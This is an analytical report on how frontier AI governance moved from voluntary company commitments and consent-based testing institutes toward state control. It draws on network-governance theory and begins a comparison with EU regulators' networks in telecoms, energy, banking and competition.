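# Multi-stakeholder governance of frontier AI and its shift toward state control under pressure

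## Networks, hierarchies and the frontier AI arrangement up to early 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them. Governing frontier AI involves deciding what rules those companies follow, who examines their models, and who controls whether a model is released. Until early 2026, very little of this rested on binding law in the United States or the United Kingdom. Developers wrote their own safety policies, and two government institutes tested models with the developers' consent. Outside evaluators, standards bodies, academics and campaign groups supplied expertise and criticism. During 2026 governments, especially the US government, began to intervene more directly. Scholars of regulation have long asked whether such loose arrangements for telephones, banks and internet addresses survive when governments act, and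 the same question now applies to AI.

### Networks, hierarchies and the ground between them

A network consists of three or more self-governing organisations that coordinate but cannot command one another. Three neighbouring farms that share a combine harvester form a network. They agree on a rota, and a farmer who dislikes it can argue or buy her own harvester, but nobody can order her to harvest on a particular day. In a hierarchy, one body, usually the state, can give binding orders and enforce them. For example, a food inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close the restaurant without the owner's consent.

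Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making shared by governments, companies, technical experts and civil society groups such as charities, unions and campaign groups. For example, a town that wants safer streets around a school might ask a committee of the council, the bus company, a traffic engineer and the parents' association to draw up a plan. The mixture is essential, because a committee of bus companies alone would be a trade association. Advocates say that people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Critics answer that there is no agreed way to choose the stakeholders. Stakeholders take part by invitation rather than by right, as voters do, and large companies tend to get influential seats.

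The school committee also shows that the categories can overlap. If the council can overturn the plan, the committee operates within a hierarchy, even if its meetings are friendly.

When a government acts in a field that a network has been running, the state may take over and replace agreement with orders. It may instead join the network and steer it, by convening the meetings, choosing the topics or hinting at a law. Or the network may continue unchanged, because the government's announcement makes little difference to who decides anything. Steering is hard to recognise from outside, since a government with a seat at the table may be one voice among many or the only voice that counts. It helps to ask about particular powers:

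1. Who sets the rules?
2. Who tests whether a product or a company meets them?
3. Who can block a product or an activity?
4. Who hears appeals?

These four powers are a device for comparing cases, and no established theory depends on them. Centralisation here means that at least one power moves from a network to a single authority. The powers can move separately, so a government can take over testing and still have no way to stop a product that does badly in the tests.

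### Who set the rules

Companies set the first rules for frontier AI because they had built the technology. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, for which a US defence research agency set the agenda and federal agencies defined the protocols. Private firms then entered a framework that the state had designed. Private laboratories, by contrast, built the foundations of large language models with private money, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024. Kim worries that governments outside the laboratory lose influence over the technology and sight of where it is going. But she also points out that governments in the 1990s did not have to build a rival crop programme to set the terms on which genetically modified crops could enter the food system. So the private origin of AI explains why companies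 set the first rules, but it is a weaker reason to expect that they will continue to do so.

The American government's first large move was to seek voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven of them to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to help outsiders report flaws. The other promises covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society,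 and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records. The administration was already drafting an executive order and discussing legislation, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as "an important bridge to government action". In the summer of 2023, the companies were clearly operating under what political scientists call a shadow of hierarchy, in which the threat of state action makes private actors cooperate voluntarily.

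The promises were narrower than the ceremony suggested. In the July version, those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind its rivals had few obligations for its next release. The September version applied those promises to new models more powerful than the same company's previous best. This closed part of the gap, but a new model that was no stronger was still not covered.

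One of the promises was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety policies into practice. Its only members are developers, so it is a network but not a multi-stakeholder body, much like the committee of bus companies.

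The detailed rules came from individual developers. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such a framework commits a company to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, which it activated in May 2025, includes classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's framework has "High" and "Critical" risk thresholds, and Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according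 to Wildeford in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

A dozen companies have similar safety frameworks, but these do not form a single set of rules. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the frameworks are strong within each company but weak between companies. Each company has its own triggers and decision-makers, and no actor has authority over all of them. If OpenAI's test results meet one of its triggers, Google is not obliged to respond.

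By early 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The lawmakers built on a type of document that the companies had invented, and they let the companies decide much of its content.

### Who tested

Developers tested their own models first, and for many releases no one else tested them before they became public. Government testing grew out of two new institutes.

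The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the first publicly backed body of its kind according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The American institute followed from Biden's executive order of the same autumn and sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which has no tradition of giving companies orders. On 29 August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their capabilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI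 Safety Institute*, describes these memoranda of understanding as not legally binding. The two companies signed while California's legislators were preparing to vote, possibly that same week, on a broad AI bill, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). The timing fits the idea of a shadow of hierarchy, but it cannot show why the companies signed.

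Both institutes then lost the word "safety" within four months of each other. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, told Parliament that the new name better reflected its work on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Under the 

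 new remit, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lays out, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against what the department calls burdensome regulation by other governments.

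Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the American institute changed. Carvao (2025) read it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie is more convincing on who does the testing, since the institute kept its staff role, its home in NIST and its dependence on consent. But Carvao is right that its purpose changed, and this took no new law. The state was steering a network it had joined when CAISI later renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk reported the renegotiation in May 2026, when the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

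Outside evaluators did the rest of the testing. METR, the best known, is a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. An evaluator like METR can study any released model and publish what it finds, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outside reviewers a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and lets them publish their criticism. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic picks them. The policy requires a review only when the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself and Anthropic has also cut a good deal from the public version. Anthropic explains this caution by saying that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for such work.

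### Who could block, and who heard appeals

Ordinarily, only the developer could stop a release, though the institutes could advise. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the 2023 promises did not explain how the results of red-teaming (testers' attempts to make a model misbehave) should affect the decision to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who appoint part of the board, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risk.

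The state had one way to enforce companies' public promises, but only after they were broken. A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that the White House promises could expose signatories to such action. However, the agency can do this only if a company has promised something definite, and many of the promises were vague.

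Developers had almost nothing to appeal, because neither institute could issue an order. A scientist, a rival or a member of the public who thought that a company had released a dangerous model might have wanted an appeal, but could turn only to newspapers and, if the law happened to fit, the courts. Anthropic's staff could report breaches of its policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to a board member. The lack of an appeals process is tolerable within a network but becomes serious once somebody acquires the power to block releases.

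### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the first thorough attempt to check whether companies had kept their White House promises. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "insider threat detection program" or "report limitations", and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

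The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), and Apple came last with 13.3. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that promise as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because with three indicators, 11 zeros and no full marks, the average cannot exceed 21 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their agreements with the US institute.

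A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring also favours the companies in some ways. The eight companies that made no audio or image models still received all four points for labelling such content. Nor does a point show that the White House caused the work, because a company may have been doing it before July 2023.

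The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. I would not treat this difference as strong evidence that membership of a network improves behaviour.

 

The same six companies also made up nearly all of the first group of signatories, and they are among the largest and most closely watched developers. Some of the gap also comes from the rubric, since companies earned the point for a forum that shares information on risks largely by belonging to the Forum. The scores do show a weakness in the design of the promises. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them, so two years later outsiders had to assess compliance from blog posts and model documentation.

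These scores are out of date, as most of the companies have since published new policies. A sharper test of voluntary promises came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its pledge to pause. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if those safeguards were not ready. This self-imposed commitment was the clearest blocking power in the arrangement.

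Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Government action had been slow. Some of the stricter safeguards looked impossible for one company alone, including a level of security against the most capable state hackers that RAND, an American research organisation, calls "currently not possible".

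The underlying argument is about collective action. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported a blunter version from an executive, who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

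The new policy keeps a conditional version of the pledge. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. The policy requires no delay in the ordinary case, a close race in which some competitors lack such measures. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to. In place of the old pledge it publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

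How much was lost is debatable. Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The old policy, they say, also gave it a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so burdensome. They initially disliked the change but came to mildly favour it, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise that nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

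Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it implies a serious weakness in governance by networks. The old pledge would have constrained Anthropic only when stopping would have hurt the company, and its board could amend the pledge before then. If the collective action argument is sound, no developer can be relied on to stop itself in a close race, and the power to stop it would have to belong to somebody with authority over all the developers. Anthropic comes close to this conclusion in its new policy, where it writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. In February 2026 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had such a body.

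## Why networks might centralise under pressure, and why they might not

Governments may not create a body that can stop every developer, even if there is a case for one. Since the 1970s, scholars have studied how networks respond to pressure, mostly in fields such as recycling, banking and disaster relief, and their explanations differ. Some think a network works best when a government backs it with a credible threat. Others expect emergencies, rivalry between states or talk of national security to centralise power. All of them have to account for the fact that officials often know less than the companies they would command.

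### The shadow of hierarchy

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, gave the best-known account of the shadow of hierarchy in *Games Real Actors Play* (1997). Negotiation is poorly suited to decisions that impose losses, because any party that would bear a loss can refuse to agree. A body that can impose a decision does not need that party's consent. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) follows Scharpf in treating hierarchy as better in principle at settling conflicts over who bears losses, though only under conditions that rarely hold in full. For example, whoever gives the orders must know enough to give sensible ones and must seek the public good rather than their own.

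The state can also influence a negotiation without giving orders. Suppose a law would cost a company £40 million and a voluntary programme would cost it £10 million. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is £40 million times the chance of a law. If it runs the programme, its expected cost is £10 million plus £40 million times the remaining chance. The programme therefore lowers the company's expected cost only if it cuts the chance of a law by more than 10/40, or 25 percentage points.

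| What the company expects of the state | Chance of a law without the programme | Chance of a law with it | Expected cost without the programme | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will never act | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| It will probably hold off if companies behave | 50% | 10% | 20 | 14 |
| It will act anyway | 90% | 90% | 36 | 46 |

A company cooperates voluntarily only if its conduct can still change what the state does. A strong state that has already decided what to do therefore gets as little voluntary cooperation as a state that nobody fears.

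This calculation ignores that money spent on the programme often reduces the later cost of obeying a law. A company that has already hired security staff, for example, will need to hire fewer when a law requires them. If the whole 10 counts towards the cost of obeying the law, a programme that cuts the chance of a law only from 90 to 80 percent lowers the expected cost from 36 to 34. Early preparation for a nearly certain law can therefore look like voluntary restraint.

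Companies also have to believe the threat. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, point out that companies' responses depend on how likely legislators are to carry it out, and in what form. Threats from divided governments are less convincing. The threat of a recycling law, for example, was less credible because the European Commission's environment department would have preferred legislation while its enterprise department wanted industry to regulate itself.

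Good behaviour by companies does not always make a law less likely. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), which uses cage-free eggs as one example, suggests that the public may conclude that companies have dealt with a problem, or may notice for the first time a problem that the law should deal with. In the second case, a company would spend 10 and make a law more likely.

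Free-riding is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that ten companies face the same costs, that legislators judge the industry as a whole, and that each company that joins the programme cuts the chance of a law by 4 points. If all ten join, the chance falls by 40 points, and each company spends 10 and saves 16. But a company's own decision to join saves it only 1.6, so it does better to let the other nine pay. All ten have the same incentive, so nobody joins. Even if there were only two companies, and each cut the chance by 20 points, joining would save a company 8 and cost it 10. The small number of frontier developers therefore does not alone solve the problem.

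Legislators can encourage companies to join by threatening to legislate unless all of them do. A company that expects the others to join then has a reason to join too, because its refusal alone would trigger legislation. But if it expects even one rival to refuse, it will also refuse. Business associations could punish companies that refuse, but Börzel notes that these associations rarely have strong enough sanctions.

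There is some evidence that the mechanism works in practice. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied the European paper and PVC industries and found that the threat of legislation prompted both to regulate themselves. The authorities did not then monitor either industry strictly or punish failure. According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, self-regulation worked poorly in the PVC industry, while strong market incentives made up for the missing supervision in the paper industry. Two industries cannot establish a general rule, but the contrast suggests that a threat can get an industry to make commitments without ensuring that it keeps them. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness because they came without any monitoring.

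Cooperation also depends on whether governments want it. Börzel argues that the more easily a government can impose its will, the more reason companies have to cooperate and the less reason the government has to invite them. A very weak government may also avoid cooperation, for fear that the companies will capture it. She concludes that cooperation needs a "medium shadow of hierarchy", in which the state is strong enough for companies to fear but still gains from sharing the work. She does not say how to measure a medium shadow in advance, so the idea is easier to apply to past cases than to future ones.

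Her argument implies that people in weak states, who most need an alternative to government, are the least likely to get one. Börzel and Risse (2010) reply in *Governance without a state* that other pressures can replace the state's threat. Multinational companies in South Africa, for instance, invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because their business depended on it and they could not rely on the government to do it. Börzel calls this pressure the shadow of anarchy. But the companies were acting out of self-interest, and at first they limited prevention and treatment to their employees and those employees' families rather than helping the wider public. AI developers who fear a disaster might similarly protect themselves first.

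If the shadow of hierarchy explains how networks behave, we would expect a network to persist while the government's threat to impose rules is credible and depends on what the companies do, and to decay when that threat fades. We would also expect orders to replace agreement if the government becomes strong enough to do the job alone, or decides to act whatever the companies do.

### Centralisation from within

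A network may also centralise without any push from the state. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) distinguishes three ways of running a network. Farmers who share a combine harvester, for example, could settle the rota together (shared governance), let the largest farm run it (a lead organisation), or set up an office with a manager who doesn't farm (a network administrative organisation).

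The form that suits a network depends on four conditions. One is the need for network-level competencies, which are the skills required to run the network itself, such as settling disputes or dealing with outsiders.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Administrative organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust among members | Widespread | Thin, and centred on the lead | Moderate, with members watching the office |
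| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for network-level competencies | Low | Moderate | High |

Shared governance breaks down as a network grows, because members have more relationships to maintain. A network of four, the number of companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, has six relationships between pairs of members, while a network of 16, the number that signed the White House commitments, has 120. Meetings take longer, some members stop attending, and those who still attend begin to decide for the rest. Provan and Kenis describe this as a tension between efficiency and inclusiveness. They expect networks to move from shared governance towards a lead organisation or a separate office, and seldom back.

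*Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of the empirical studies that cite the article, concludes that researchers have adopted its vocabulary but that the theory needs more development and testing. This sort of centralisation also differs from a takeover by the state. The farmers can dismiss their manager or leave the network, and the lead organisation may be a company. On this account, growth and weaker agreement should produce a coordinator with more influence over rules and perhaps over testing, but they give no particular reason to expect the coordinator to be a government or to be able to block anything.

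### Crisis and command

Emergencies can lead more directly to centralised command. According to the psychologists Driskell and Salas, one of the most frequently cited propositions about organisations is that authority becomes more centralised under stress. The reasoning is that committees need time to reach agreement, and there is little time in an emergency. People also want to know who is in charge, and senior officials want control because they expect the blame if things go wrong.

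The claim that pressure centralises decision-making is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Crisis Decision-Making*, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) reconsidered it for small groups of decision-makers, central government intervention in crises, and the doctrines that governments write for emergencies. They concluded that centralisation is one pattern among several. People on the spot may act before national leaders understand what has happened, and leaders sometimes avoid a decision that could ruin them, so a plan that puts a minister in charge is poor evidence that the minister will take charge.

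Power may also move towards those with knowledge rather than rank. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) contrasts the hypothesis that a crisis team centres on its leader with the hypothesis that it centres on its expert. The person who best understands a failing AI model may work for the company that built it, so a crisis could make ministers more dependent on that company even as they formally take control.

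American emergency services have tried to combine command with a network. Their Incident Command System places organisations such as fire brigades, police forces and hospitals under a single hierarchy for the duration of an emergency. *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2009) found that the network persisted under this hierarchy. Organisations still shared authority and fought over it, and commanders needed trust as well as formal powers.

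A crisis should therefore transfer blocking power quickly, for example through an emergency order, while much of the practical work stays with the people already doing it. The thesis is less helpful about what happens afterwards, because incident command ends with the incident, whereas emergency powers that a government writes into permanent law can continue after the crisis is over.

### Regulators across borders

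Governments can form networks of their own. In *A New World Order* (2004), the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that officials from different countries could manage global problems together without a world government. Bank supervisors, competition authorities and judges already exchanged information, helped each other with enforcement and learned from each other's rules. They could move faster than diplomats negotiating a treaty, and each remained answerable at home.

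In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Pierre-Hugues Verdier, another legal scholar, disputed how far this could go. He argued that the accountability Slaughter valued leads regulators to defend national interests, however well they get on with foreign colleagues, because they answer to their own parliaments and hear mostly from their own industries. Whether a network succeeds then depends on the problem its members are trying to solve.

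If two countries that test AI models only need a common format for reporting results, any shared format will do, and neither country gains by abandoning it later. A network can manage that with a few meetings. If each country's companies have already built their systems around a different format, the countries have a distributive conflict, because both still want a common format but one of them will have to pay for the change. If both countries promise to delay a profitable model, each may gain by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. They then need a way to detect and punish cheating, which a network of equals usually lacks.

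Banking illustrates the role of power in such conflicts. Before the 1988 Basel Accord on how much capital banks must hold, the United States and Britain reached their own agreement, and the prospect of losing access to their markets put pressure on Japan and others to join. The network produced the common rule, but two powerful members had already made it harder to refuse. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report a similar limit among European energy regulators, who worked together to produce workable technical guidelines but were less successful at handling conflicts over who gained and who lost.

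Verdier's argument does not imply that a central authority will appear when a network fails. If no state can impose an answer, the members may keep meeting and issue a vague statement. International networks are therefore likely to last longest where they share information and methods. On questions of cost or restraint, they are likely to follow the strongest members or stall.

### Control of chokepoints

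Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists, explained one source of that strength in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They were writing about systems such as international payments and the internet, rather than groups of organisations that agree on rules. These systems tend to grow unevenly because each newcomer wants to connect to the hub that most others already use, so the hub grows and alternatives shrink. A system that nobody designed to serve a particular state can end up running through a few companies in a few countries.

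A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages tell banks where to send money, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions and strong American pressure. This could hurt even banks outside Europe and America because they depended on SWIFT.

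A state that hosts a hub can control it only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, and heavy use of this power encourages other countries to build a way round it. This route to centralisation differs from the shadow of hierarchy because a government that controls a chokepoint can block an activity without persuading the network to change its rules or knowing how to write better ones. The mechanism is at least plausible for frontier AI, which has few developers and depends on scarce computing hardware. It would let the states that host the hubs block activities, and leave other governments to negotiate with them or look for alternatives.

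### When an issue becomes a matter of security

Governments also need a justification for using such powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process, which they called securitisation, in *Security* (1998). *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises it as successfully framing something as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. The framing succeeds only if an audience accepts it, so a minister cannot securitise an issue just by calling it a threat.

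Suppose a model gives dangerous answers about computer systems. If officials treat this as a product fault, the usual response is more testing and perhaps a recall. If they treat the same fault as a danger to national defence, they can more easily justify secrecy, a rapid order and the exclusion of outside critics. Securitisation changes who seems entitled to deal with the fault, and is likely to shut out civil society groups and foreign experts who lack security clearance.

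Pressure need not lead to the same institutions everywhere. Guo and Zhang collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appeared together within a window of 15 words or word-like units. "Safety" was most strongly associated with health in the European texts and with robustness in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the equivalent term, which also means security, was most strongly associated with stability. Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments use a shared vocabulary for different things: a product to certify, a system to optimise and an infrastructure to keep stable.

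The method shows how officials write, but not who can stop a release. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked. The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" did not give it power to compel a test. If securitisation matters in a given case, we would expect officials to use the new language to justify an exceptional power, and oversight by outsiders to shrink as that power grows.

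### What the state cannot do alone

A practical problem works against all these pressures. Héritier and Lehmkuhl explain that governments delegate tasks because they lack expertise, time or political attention, or because they want a policy to survive the next election. Their account uses principal-agent theory, in which a principal (here the government) delegates a task to an agent that may know more and want something different. They suggest that the more technically complex the field, the harder it is for the principal to control the agent.

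With AI, officials depend on the company even before the state makes any decision. An official who wants to test an unreleased model needs access to it, people who can design the test, and enough knowledge of the model to tell whether a reassuring result means the model is safe or the test was badly designed. The company has all three. A law can compel access, but a resentful company may supply only what the law requires. The state therefore has a reason to keep the company involved in governance even when it has the power to give orders.

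In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated government capabilities against scenarios such as a loss of control over an AI system. They judged that most of the capabilities could not be used in time without earlier preparation, and found the gap wider for those that involved private AI infrastructure. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and hold the results tentatively. The pilot supports the idea that governments would struggle to act alone, but it does not measure how much they would struggle.

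Dependence can also preserve a bad network. Börzel warns that a government without its own expertise may be unable to judge which policies serve the public, or to resist companies that press for weak ones. Expertise does not guarantee agreement. Héritier and Lehmkuhl cite European talks in which employers and trade unions reached deadlock even though they knew their field better than the officials did.

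The state can reduce its dependence on private expertise by hiring specialists, paying independent evaluators or comparing what rival companies tell it. More important, the four powers require different amounts of knowledge. Good tests are difficult to design, and detailed rules are almost as difficult, but a ban can be crude, and an official who cannot explain how a model works can still sign an order against its release. Dependence on private expertise should therefore do much more to protect the network's role in testing than to protect companies from being blocked.

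### Rival predictions

More than one of these mechanisms can operate at once, so the fact that a government gained power doesn't show which of them caused it. The order and details of events are better evidence.

One useful sign is how companies behave once a binding rule becomes certain. If they cooperated only to prevent it, they should lose interest in voluntary work that the rule does not require. If officials still need their knowledge, the joint testing and technical meetings should continue, perhaps with the same people.

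How long centralisation lasts helps to show whether it came from a crisis or from control of a chokepoint. Powers that a government takes because there is no time to consult should weaken when the emergency passes, unless legislators make them permanent. Control over a hub lasts as long as others depend on it, even without an emergency. A network that centralises because it has grown too large for its members to run together should change more slowly, with a coordinator gaining influence before any dramatic event.

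These explanations also differ on who gains power. Chokepoints favour the government with jurisdiction over the developers or their hardware, while framing AI as a security issue could strengthen any government that persuades its own public. If Verdier is right, international bodies will gain little authority over burdensome restraints, even when every member says the danger is serious, and may lose influence that no one else gains.

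Continued meetings are weak evidence that a network has kept its influence under pressure, because governments often keep the old committees after they start making the important decisions elsewhere. Better evidence would be a case where a government had the legal power, the motive and the staff to decide alone, and the network still set the rules or overturned a decision.

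## European regulators' networks in telecoms, energy, banking and competition

Between 1997 and 2004, national regulators in the European Union formed networks to coordinate their work on telecoms, energy, banking and competition. The networks operated under the same treaties and courts, and for largely the same governments, but by 2014 they had developed differently. Telecoms regulators had kept most of their powers. Energy regulators had gained a European agency that they largely controlled. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) had taken over supervision of the biggest banks. Competition authorities still worked as a network, although the European Commission could take cases away from them.

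The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the member governments and the elected European Parliament usually have to approve. It can also take a government to court for failing to apply EU law.

### Why the EU built networks

For decades most European governments owned their telephone and electricity companies and had little reason to coordinate regulation. Thatcher and Coen (2008), in *Reshaping European Regulatory Space*, note that the telecoms ministers met only twice between 1959 and 1977. From the late 1980s the EU passed laws to open these markets to competition and left enforcement to national regulators.

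This gave each country a chance to cheat. Suppose EU law requires a former telephone monopoly to let rivals use its lines at a price that reflects its costs. A national regulator could keep foreign rivals out by accepting an inflated estimate of those costs, while the former monopoly expanded into countries with stricter regulators. Governments were keener on outside supervision of their neighbours' markets than of their own.

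A single European regulator might have solved the problem, and Martin Bangemann, the commissioner responsible for telecoms, supported a European agency in the 1990s. Governments refused, and Bangemann later conceded that "it would have been too much to ask of member states". EU law was also an obstacle, because lawyers then interpreted the Meroni doctrine as barring the Commission from delegating rule-making to an agency. A regulator that wrote its own rules would therefore have needed a change to the treaties.

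In energy, the Commission first tried multi-stakeholder forums. The Florence Forum on electricity (1998) and the Madrid Forum on gas (1999) brought together officials, regulators, companies, consumer groups and academics. The forums worked by consensus and struggled with hard decisions. They could not settle matters such as cross-border tariffs because suppliers with money at stake took part. In 2000 ten national energy regulators, impatient with the forums, set up their own network without companies, ministries or the Commission. The forums went on meeting, but the regulators no longer depended on them.

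Telecoms and securities regulators had formed similar clubs in 1997. Between 2001 and 2003 the EU added official networks, including the European Regulators Group for telecoms, ERGEG for electricity and gas, and the Committee of European Banking Supervisors. They could advise the Commission and issue guidelines but could not give orders to their members. Coen and Thatcher (2008), in *Network governance and multi-level delegation*, concluded that network governance had spread less than it seemed, because the new bodies had few formal powers or resources and depended heavily on the Commission.

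Burkard Eberlein and Abraham Newman were more optimistic in *Escaping the International Governance Dilemma?* (2008). Like Slaughter, they thought regulators could cooperate across borders without an international authority above them, because each already has legal authority at home. A guideline from a network without powers becomes binding once a national regulator uses its own powers to apply it. Boeger and Corkin, describing this argument in *Institutional Path-dependencies in Europe’s Networked Modes of Governance*, emphasise that regulators can also use their authority and expertise to influence the design of new institutions.

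### Telecoms: regulators defend their network

In 2002 the Commission gained the power to veto national telecoms regulators' market definitions and their findings on whether a company had significant power in a market. It could not veto remedies, which are the obligations a regulator imposes on such a company, such as renting its lines to rivals at a set price. In November 2007 the Commission proposed extending its veto to remedies and creating a European Electronic Communications Market Authority to advise it.

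Boeger and Corkin reconstructed the negotiations from documents and 44 interviews. They drew 21 of their interviewees from national regulators because they wanted to know whether a network could shape its own future. Soon after consultations opened in 2005, the regulators agreed on a two-page document that rejected a central regulator and proposed a stronger network with a small secretariat. A project team then followed the negotiations and prepared responses. The network presented itself as a neutral technical adviser, while individual regulators lobbied their ministries and members of the European Parliament.

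These regulators did not simply carry out their governments' wishes. The British government supported the veto over remedies, but Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, opposed it. Ofcom turned instead to members of the European Parliament and to foreign regulators who could influence their own governments.

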